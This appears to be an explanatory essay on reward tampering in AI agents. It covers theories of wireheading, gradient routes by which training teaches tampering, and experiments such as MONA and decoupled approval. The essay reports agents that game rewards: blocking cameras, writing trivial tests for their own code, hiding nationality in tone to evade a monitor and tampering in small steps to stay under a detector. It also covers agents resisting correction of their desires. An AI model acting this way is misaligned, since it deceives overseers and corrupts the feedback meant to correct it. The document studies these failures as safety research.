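Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the human brain, extends the question to agents that plan. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* has a fixed reward function, a learned model of the world and a learned critic. The critic assigns a value to each thought or plan, and the agent chooses plans with high values. The agent can't run the reward function on hypothetical plans, so it has to rely on the critic, which has learned from rewards the agent has already received.

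Byrnes compares this arrangement to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent's desire for something is 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as changing the agent's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time. The agent and demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent itself pursues whatever the demon has taught it to desire so far.

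The agent might come to desire reward itself. Byrnes separates a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak kind to be more likely, because the credit-assignment process also gives credit to food, friendship and anything else the agent is thinking about when reward arrives. The drive may be weaker still if credit goes mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, because the reward signal then comes slightly too late to get much of it.

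Byrnes's "finders keepers" effect also favours older desires. Once the critic predicts a reward accurately, there is no prediction error to change what it values. A child who has learned that sweets are enjoyable may later learn that the enjoyment consists of certain signals in the brain, but this doesn't make the child crave the signals. Similarly, if the assistant's critic already predicts 0.6 for helping and the survey returns 0.6, discovering that the reward is a number in a database creates no prediction error, so the critic doesn't learn to value the database.

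This holds only until the agent tampers. If it alters the survey and receives a reward of 1.0 instead of the expected 0.6, the prediction error is +0.4, and training reinforces whatever the agent was representing at the time, which probably includes the survey.

An agent that understands this may choose never to try tampering. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of avoiding cigarettes for fear of addiction. The agent can predict that tampering would bring a high reward and change what it wants. But it evaluates that plan with its present critic, and a critic that assigns high value to tidy rooms or healthy users may rate the plan badly.

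The same foresight can work against the developers, because an agent with bad desires has just as much reason to avoid experiences that would correct them, much like the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that walked around the user. Byrnes expects a planning agent to sabotage the demon by default, unless it has come to approve of the demon's work. So an agent that doesn't care about reward might still interfere with the reward process to stop it from changing the agent's goals.

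### Too much moulding and too little

Byrnes doesn't find this account reassuring. The updates that teach the critic also keep pulling its valuations towards the reward function, including the parts the designers got wrong. If the function counts signs of human happiness, a capable agent can score more by forcing people to show them, or by altering the people. With enough updates, the critic will come to value such plans. Byrnes sums up this pressure as "The river wants to flow into the sea", and expects it to get past safeguards that the designers thought sufficient.

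In a comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about when training produces reward-seeking, Byrnes imagines an agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize control of its own reward signal, which is wireheading. It might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever, on pain of death. Or it might suggest good exercise routines, as intended. If Turner is right, the first outcome becomes less likely, but an agent that cares only about heart rate, sleep and steps, and not about reward, can still produce the second.

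Byrnes thinks that simply stopping updates to the critic after a set time, while the world model keeps learning, won't keep the critic from learning the errors, because it may learn them before the right lesson. Byrnes expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the first rule is no more complicated and is more closely tied to what the trainer visibly reacts to.

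Even well-timed stopping has drawbacks. Which desires the agent keeps will depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps on chance, so developers will find them hard to predict. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with applying a fixed desire to new situations. Suppose developers find the concept "human flourishing" in the agent's world model, make it strongly desirable and block further changes. The concept is a loose set of associations, and new technology or social change can create situations where some of them hold and others don't. A person unsure whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing can keep imagining it and noticing how it feels. The agent has no human social instincts to consult, so its answer could be badly wrong.

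Human compassion may show a middle course. Byrnes suggests that people learn to recognise others' feelings mainly when they are physically together, and that this learning pauses when they are apart. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray friends who will never find out. An AI equivalent would block some updates and allow others. Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison" and offers no design for such a system.

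### Does the order of learning matter?

Finders keepers and deliberate avoidance both depend on the agent acquiring good desires first. Turner makes a similar claim about neural networks in general. Suppose an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows about its training. Making diamonds already earns it high reward, so when it later learns where reward comes from, little unexpected reward is left to build up a competing motive, an effect researchers call gradient starvation. On this account, developers should worry more about when they give rewards than about what they reward.

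Critics reply that the order of training examples may hardly matter. In some mathematical approximations of large networks, an example pushes the parameters in much the same direction whenever it arrives, so all the candidate explanations of reward are effectively present from the start. An accurate model of the process that issues reward will predict reward at least as well as any rival, so no feedback can count against it. Even supporters of this reply are unsure of it, and think it may fit language models better than agents trained mainly by reinforcement. Turner rejects its premise that an agent's motives are hypotheses about where reward comes from. He also gives an extreme case in which order must matter: an agent that values diamonds could learn about its training and switch off its own learning, after which no reward could change its values.

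Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* suggests when each side is right. In these simple simulations, training makes each behaviour more or less common in proportion to how often it already occurs and how far its reward is above or below average. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common gets the bigger push and eventually dominates. Two motives that lead to identical behaviour in training also earn the same reward, so the starting mix determines which survives, and the difference between them shows only in new situations.

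The result changes when one behaviour earns a higher reward. Geodesic gives faithful work a reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and gives a hack that always works a reward of 1. Suppose the model starts by working faithfully half the time, hacking 1% of the time and failing the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.41, so the push towards faithful work is 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.2, and the push towards hacking is 0.01 × 0.59, or about 0.006. Faithful work therefore takes over at first. Once the failures have gone, the average reward is about 0.8, which faithful work no longer beats. Hacking still does, so with enough further training it replaces faithful work.

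In this model, a good start only delays a hack that earns more reward. But the delay can be very long, because training samples a limited number of attempts. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt will probably not occur in a million attempts, and Turner's argument requires only that it doesn't occur.

Experiments with language models confirm that the starting mix of policies can matter. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) took a model containing two policies, called Alice and Bob, and trained it on one of two sets of prompts with the same underlying questions. Accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on the other because training had selected one policy, although the model could still answer the questions. The researchers built the mixture on purpose, so the result shows that such selection is possible but not how often it happens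 in ordinary training.

### The wrapper-mind reply

According to another reply to Turner, the variety of tasks in modern training pushes an agent towards becoming a "wrapper-mind", whose whole way of thinking serves one fixed goal, in this case the training target. The reasoning is that an agent trained on a single task can manage with habits, but one that must handle thousands of unfamiliar tasks can't store a habit for each, so it needs a general ability to work out new methods. Those methods must aim at something. If they aim at a stand-in for the training target, the agent will eventually score badly on a task where the two differ, and training will correct it.

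A related criticism is that training would favour reasoning about reward on ordinary tasks, long before the agent had any chance to tamper. Human ratings almost never match good work exactly, so an agent that chooses its answer by predicting the rater's score can usually score slightly higher than one that simply tries to do the job.

Defenders of the reinforcement view answer that an agent can score well while privately valuing something else, if it understands that a low score would lead to retraining. It would get the same reward as an agent that pursues the target for its own sake. An agent's habits also limit what training can correct. A boat-racing program that has learned to circle a lagoon for points seldom reaches the finish, so training can seldom reinforce finishing. The argument is also circular if "varied enough" just means "varied enough to produce an agent that pursues the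 target".

The reply also gives less reason to expect tampering than it first appears to. Its supporters have clarified that by "the target" they mean the goal the rewards imply, such as winning a race, not the reward signal. A wrapper-mind devoted to winning would have no more use for a faked score than Turner's robot has for its button.

*Physics of RL* models the point about variety mathematically. The agent approaches each task either by reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or by using a method specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. Reward-seeking comes to dominate once there are enough different tasks, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific methods do. This can happen even if reward-seeking starts out rare, but each tenfold drop in its starting probability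 multiplies the number of tasks needed by a roughly constant factor.

The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly never helps the reward-seeking approach. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied tasks favour general skills of every kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like these with numbers.

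Even if variety does favour motives tied to doing well in training, the agent need not end up seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is just one of a family of simple motives that training would favour equally.

### The first chance to tamper

Suppose the survey assistant has always helped its users, has never altered a form, and now notices that it could. Cohen and colleagues would expect a sufficiently advanced agent to try it, as long as enough conversations remained to make the test worthwhile. Turner would expect the assistant to go on helping. The main exceptions would be an assistant that had picked up ideas about chasing reward from text it was trained on earlier, or one whose past shortcuts were similar enough to altering a form for the habit to spread.

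Byrnes makes no single prediction, because the assistant's choice depends on how its critic rates the plan when the assistant thinks of it. The critic might reject the plan if it values users' health, but might approve if it has already learned to value high survey scores, even if the assistant has never changed the form. On the wrapper-mind account, the choice depends on which goal the varied training implied. The assistant would change the form if it had learned to pursue the recorded score, but not if it had learned to pursue people's wellbeing.

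Turner and a critic have argued over a similar case, in which an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 point each, can see that a blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze. Turner thinks a sufficiently reflective agent could stay out of the maze, because eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries. The critic replies that an agent able to foresee the effect on its training can also foresee the 100 points, and expects existing planning algorithms to go straight for the blueberry. They disagree because Turner assumes the agent judges the future by its present desires, while the critic assumes it uses predicted reward.

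The accounts mostly agree that once an agent has tampered and been rewarded for it, the next update makes tampering more likely, unless the agent prevents it. An experiment that forces an agent to tamper many times therefore can't show which account is right, but the agent's behaviour at the first opportunity might. A refusal would still be ambiguous, since it could come from habit, from a critic that gives the plan a low value, or from fear of being caught.

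A better test has the system choose between getting a higher score without finishing the task and finishing the task for no gain in score. Turner has said it would count against the 2022 argument if a system, after ordinary training, chose the score more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and acted on the reward signal itself. Existing experiments measure milder behaviour, and their results conflict. OpenAI and Apollo found that later versions of a model from one training run sided more with its grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

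## How gradients and training setups can teach an agent to tamper

Whether an agent learns to tamper depends partly on how the training algorithm turns a score into new parameters, which parameters it may change, and how far back it gives credit for a reward. Training on a welfare signal can produce behaviour that inflates the signal in five ways. Turner's argument applies to agents that must try tampering before training can reinforce it, but some setups don't have this requirement.

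### Trying it and being reinforced

Most policy-gradient methods use the score-function gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is its expected reward, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $V$ is the critic's forecast. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction that makes $a$ more likely, and the reward only sets how far to move along it. The update contains no information about what other actions would have earned.

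Take the invented wellbeing survey. Give each of the assistant's three actions an adjustable number $z$, and let a softmax function turn these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

After the assistant takes action $a$, the number for each action $b$ changes by

$$\Delta z_b = \alpha\,(r - V)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(b)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. All three numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of one third, and the critic predicts 0.8. Let the learning rate be 1. The assistant alters the survey and receives 1.0, an error of +0.2. The number for altering rises by 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.133, and the other two fall by about 0.067. Altering now has a probability of 37.9%, and helping and flattery have 31.0% each.

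This route works only if the agent tries tampering, as Turner's argument assumes, and the attempt scores higher than the critic predicted. Using a neural network weakens the first condition slightly. The same parameters affect many actions, so an update that reinforces a mild trick may also make a bolder one more likely, even if the agent has never tried it.

Chance and training settings affect how soon a rare trick becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small language models could exploit loopholes in coding tasks. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach this point sooner. The same starting model could reach it at very different times if the researchers changed the learning rate, the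 order of the problems or the number of attempts at each problem. More attempts per problem led to earlier onset, which makes sense if a rare hack has to occur before training can reinforce it.

The researchers also built a simulator that ignores the model's parameters and tracks only the model's chances of solving, hacking or failing each problem, with results on one problem affecting behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the typical onset of hacking for eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an error of 23.5%, so the onset varies a lot even between runs with identical settings.

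An agent also has to try good behaviour before training can reinforce it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a set of small grid worlds from safety research into text games for language models. Some of these games have a visible reward that the model receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, in which the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before finding the safer one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and a training bonus for varied actions did not solve the problem.

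### Following the scorer's slope

Some algorithms don't have to wait for a lucky attempt. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force in a robot's joint, and the scorer is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how the score would change if the action changed slightly. This gives the pathwise gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat R(s,a)}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

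The scorer $\hat R$ can be a reward model or a critic. The first factor is the scorer's slope at the current action, and the second is how the policy's parameters affect that action. Several widely used algorithms for robot control train the policy through a critic in this way.

Suppose an assistant has a single setting, $x$, for how warmly it writes, from 0 to 1. Users would rate its replies at $0.6 + 0.4x - 0.8x^2$, which is highest at $x = 0.25$ and falls to 0.2 at $x = 1$. The developer trains a reward model on fairly cool replies, and it learns the line $0.6 + 0.4x$. The line's slope is 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.04 to $x$. Starting from 0.25, the assistant reaches maximum warmth in 19 updates, during which no user rates its replies. The reward model now predicts a rating of 1.0, but users would give 0.2.

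Score-function training on the same reward model could also teach the policy to exploit the error, but only by sampling warmer replies and comparing their scores. The pathwise gradient points towards the error before the policy has produced a reply that contains it. However, if the predicted score dips before it rises, the gradient points away from the error, whereas an agent that samples varied actions may get past the dip by chance.

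The reward model's gradient leads more readily to proxy gaming than to tampering, because it reflects only what the reward model computes, and altering the survey form happens outside that computation. But if a critic has learned from another agent's records that altering the form raises reward, its gradient could steer a policy toward altering it, even if that policy has never done so.

A policy can still learn through gradients to exploit a frozen reward model's errors, because freezing the model neither corrects the errors nor blocks the gradients. A stop-gradient between the reward model and the policy does block them, but the policy then receives the score only as a number, and the developer has to train it by reinforcing the actions it tries that score well. Language models mostly learn this way already, because words are discrete and gradients can't pass through the choice of a word.

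### Changing the scorer instead of the behaviour

A training algorithm lowers a number called the loss, and it will use any parameter it has access to. Suppose the loss is the negative of the score, and the algorithm can adjust both the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the scorer's parameters $\phi$:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = -\hat R_\phi(s, a_\theta), \qquad \Delta\phi = \alpha\,\frac{\partial \hat R_\phi}{\partial \phi}$$

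The update to $\phi$ makes the scorer give the same behaviour a higher score. In the simplest case, the scorer adds a constant $b$ to its assessment of each reply. Raising $b$ always raises the score by an equal amount, so with a learning rate of 0.01, forty updates add 0.4. The score for helping rises from 0.6 to 1.0 while the assistant's behaviour does not change, and a developer watching the training curve sees what looks like steady improvement.

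Continuing to train the scorer on real ratings limits the inflation but doesn't remove it. If the loss also includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} b^2$ for departing from those ratings, $b$ stops growing at $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, every reply still scores 0.1 too high.

Few developers would deliberately give a policy control over its reward model, but sharing layers between the two can do this less visibly. Suppose both use a network $h_\omega$ to represent the conversation, and the reward model's score is $w \cdot h_\omega(s,a)$. Freezing the weights $w$ doesn't protect the score, because updates to $\omega$ change the features those weights multiply. Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that switches to another code for its beliefs has the same fault, because the inputs to the scoring formula change meaning while the formula stays fixed.

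This kind of tampering therefore requires the policy's loss to change parameters that the score depends on. An ordinary critic also changes during training, but its own loss rewards accurate forecasts rather than high ones. Keeping the two losses and their parameters separate prevents this kind of tampering. Designs that combine an identity term and a welfare term in one loss have to specify which parameters each term may change. The language models that Africa and Ting study are a related case, since the same weights produce both the answer and its grade.

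It is debatable whether this counts as tampering by the agent, because the training algorithm, not the agent, changes the scorer. But as in function tampering, the scoring function becomes too generous.

### Setting up later feedback

When an agent acts many times in the same environment, an early action can change the scores that later actions receive. Multi-step training gives the early action credit for this by using the whole return $R_t$ in place of the immediate reward:

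$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the assistant talks to the same person indefinitely. Helping earns 0.6 per conversation. Altering the form takes up one conversation, which the person rates 0, but the form then records 1.0 for every later conversation. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, helping forever is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ and altering the form is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so altering earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, helping is worth 6 and altering is worth 9.

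A critic can help the agent learn this faster. Once the critic has learned that a conversation with an altered form is worth 10, the step that alters the form has a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = +3, even though that step's reward is 0. The agent still has to try altering the form, but training can then reinforce that step without the agent collecting the later rewards again each time.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of learning in several small experiments at Google DeepMind. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it records a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera is input tampering, and it takes several moves that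 earn no points by themselves.

In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the first model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it switched to programs that always returned the same value. Because the tests were part of the scoring process, the model had learned to weaken the scoring of its own programs.

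### Selection by an outer loop

Developers often train several versions of a system and keep the best. This adds an outer loop of selection around the inner loop of ordinary learning, and the two loops can favour different behaviour. The inner learner may optimise only the next reward, $r_t$, while the outer loop compares versions by a later reward, $r_{t+T}$, which earlier actions have influenced. Selection can teach tampering in this way only if the effects of those actions last until the comparison and benefit the version that caused them.

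Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system caused, such as when a news feed changes what its readers like. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the shift would improve the system's performance but the system learns as if the incentive weren't there.

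Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

One experiment was a game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
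| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

On every move, defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward on the next move by 1. An agent that considers only its present reward should defect every time, for an average of −0.5, whereas cooperating every time earns an average of 0. Cooperation is the warning sign here, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to influence its reward later.

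The learners that adjusted their policies directly almost always defected when they trained alone. With population-based training and large populations, they often cooperated, although the inner algorithm and the rewards were the same. A longer time horizon explains part of this, since selection favours learners whose past moves have left them in a good position. But cooperation was also common when selection took place after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favoured cooperators because of a correlation. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to collect the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table.

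The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. The researchers ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which should make future rewards irrelevant. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will act as if the future didn't matter.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click on. Showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. The service can therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among systems with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above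 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can strengthen them but doesn't measure how strong they are among real people.

A similar process could affect a wellbeing assistant. Suppose a company has two versions, both trained only on the rating that follows each reply. One happens to tell users that their lives are going well, which lowers today's rating by 0.05 but raises next week's by 0.1. Training discourages this habit because it counts only the immediate rating. But if the company compares average ratings over several weeks, keeps the better version and starts the next round from it, the habit will spread. Repeated retraining on user data creates this pressure when the company selects among the results. Without selection, the assistant may still change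 its users and then learn from the changed users, but nothing favours the changes that raise its score.

The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, so that when one learner improves its surroundings, a competitor gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

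### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Training reinforces tampering only when the action that corrupts the score is also the action that the score reinforces. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates these two actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the answer. This answer, called approval, is the supervisor's judgment of how good $k$ would be in this situation, including its long-term consequences, so the agent needs to consider only one step at a time.

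Let $A(k)$ be the supervisor's honest approval of $k$, and let $c(a)$ be whatever the executed action adds to the recorded score by tampering. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(k)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The tampering term splits into two factors because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is always zero:

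$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(k)}{\pi(k)} = \nabla\sum_k \pi(k) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so a bonus that applies equally to every query can't make all of them more likely. On average, the update is the same as without tampering. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the split is impossible.

For example, suppose the survey assistant either helps, which the supervisor rates 0.6, or alters the form, which the supervisor rates 0.4. Altering the form adds 0.3 to whatever score it records. In ordinary training, altering receives 0.7, helping receives 0.6, and altering wins. Decoupled training records these scores:

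| Action carried out | Score if asked about helping | Score if asked about altering |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Altering the form | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Helping now leads by 0.2, the same margin as in the supervisor's honest ratings. The cancellation holds only on average, so tampering still makes individual updates noisier.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Some tampering that breaks this assumption does limited harm. If the altered form recorded 1.0 for every question, the averages would be 0.8 for helping and 0.7 for altering the form, so helping would still lead by a smaller margin. An agent that tampered all the time would learn nothing, because every answer would be identical. The method fails if the tampering favours particular questions. If the altered form added 0.6 only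 to questions about altering, the averages would be 0.6 for helping and 0.7 for altering, and training would reinforce tampering again. Influence on people may often favour particular questions in this way, since an assistant that has charmed its user may win more approval for charm than for anything else.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulator by Kumar and colleagues that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

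| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

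The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent moves them by accident. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval moved them no more often. Much of the improvement over standard training came from two changes made before decoupling: replacing rewards with approval and optimising one step at a time. Agents trained with only these two changes did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering in the policy-gradient agent and about half in the Q-learning agent.

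Penalising detected tampering failed even though the detector had worked well on an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

These results come from one main task and usually two training runs per agent. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. Real supervisors would have to judge the long-term value of actions the agent hasn't taken. This is especially difficult with a welfare signal, because a person can say how a conversation left them feeling but can only guess how they would have felt after a reply they never received. Decoupled approval therefore replaces people's reports of their wellbeing with predictions of it. It also doesn't correct supervisors' mistakes, so if people overrate flattery when someone proposes it, the agent will learn to flatter.

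### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, is short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It targets schemes that unfold over several steps. At each step $i$, the agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step in advance. In the example where altering the form takes up a whole conversation, altering earns 0 at once and helping earns 0.6. Training favours altering only if the overseer approves of it by more than the difference.

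Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state and rewards, but not later ones. It can therefore have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. They acknowledge that MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the invented survey, flattery would still earn more reward than helping.

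In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its programs did better on separate tests that it hadn't written. For the sorting problem, its program simply used the programming language's sorting function.

In a third experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each application based on the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

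The model trained in the ordinary way exceeded this limit without triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The same change hardly affected the MONA model, which scored about 0.4.

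The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it rarely tried the open approach that training would have reinforced.

MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, as well as what the agent happens to try. To test whether it works only by keeping agents from discovering hacks, the researchers started a Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned this and learned to push a single box into the hole.

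The protection depends on where approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers used the decision of a frozen copy of a model as approval for the rewritten application. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through tone, and the hack returned. Similarly, if a wellbeing assistant's overseer waited to see next month's survey before approving today's reply, the assistant would again have an incentive to influence that survey.

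### What short-sightedness costs

Relying on the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a mistake and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it, since no overseer would have approved. In principle, perfect approval would avoid this loss, since the researchers prove that it leads to the best possible policy. They also prove that approval based on an expert's own prospects leads to a policy at least as good as the expert's. But perfect approval requires an overseer who already knows the value of every action. Developers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead, which tends to improve performance but makes hacks more likely. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they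 consider better monitoring sufficient.

An early follow-up suggests that agents trained with MONA could perform the intended task much less often when the overseer is a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that an agent given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. An agent trained using MONA with ideal approval never did so and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

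This is weak evidence about both safety and performance. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most setups only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so longer training might produce a competent agent, a hacking one, or neither.

A remedy for one way that agents learn to tamper can also leave another in place. A company could train several assistants with MONA and then keep the one with the best survey results after a month. Each assistant would have learned only from immediate reward and approval, but the final choice would again favour assistants that influence later surveys.

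| Route | What it requires | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing what the agent tries | The agent tries tampering, and the result beats the critic's forecast | Keeping the reward process out of reach; decoupled approval, if tampering affects all queries equally |
| Following the scorer's slope | Gradients pass from the scorer to the policy, with an uphill path to an error | A stop-gradient between scorer and policy, although the agent can still find the error by trial |
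| Changing the scorer | The policy's loss can change parameters that the score depends on | Separate losses and no shared trainable parameters |
| Setting up later feedback | Actions have lasting effects on feedback, and training gives them credit for later rewards | One-step training with approval that doesn't depend on outcomes |
| Selection by an outer loop | Selection uses results that a version's earlier actions have influenced | Selecting on measures the versions can't influence; context swapping in simple tests, but not in the news simulation |

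## The separation view: keep identity, welfare signal and critic apart

Training can teach tampering when gradients pass from a scorer to the policy, or when the policy's loss changes the scorer itself. Both routes depend on how the system's parts are connected. On the separation view, developers should build the agent's identity, its welfare signal and the components that judge it as distinct parts, and control which of them each update may change.

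Samuel Pedrielli, an independent researcher in Bologna, has developed a version of this idea for welfare signals. The first outline, *Ego‑Centric Architecture for AGI Safety* (2025), proposes tying an agent's identity to human welfare, so that by preserving itself the agent also preserves people's wellbeing. Pedrielli uses words like "ego" and "self" for parts of the program and doesn't claim that the system is conscious.

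### An identity in layers

The design gives a language model an explicit identity state, which is a set of nested vectors, $a = (a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(m)})$. The innermost vector, $a^{(1)}$, is the core and should change least. The outer ones represent values, skills and adjustments to the current context. Small trained layers compute these vectors from the model's ordinary internal activity, and the rest of the system is meant to use them when it makes decisions.

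An identity loss keeps the vectors steady:

$$L_{\text{id}} = \lambda_c \,\big\|a^{(1)}_{t+1} - a^{(1)}_t\big\|^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \lambda_j \,\text{Reg}_j$$

The first term penalises any change in the core from one step to the next. Each $\text{Reg}_j$ penalises changes in an outer vector and any mismatch between it and its inner neighbour. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each penalty.

The welfare proxy $C$ is a single number that the system reads off the core:

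$$C = \sigma\big(w \cdot a^{(1)} + b\big)$$

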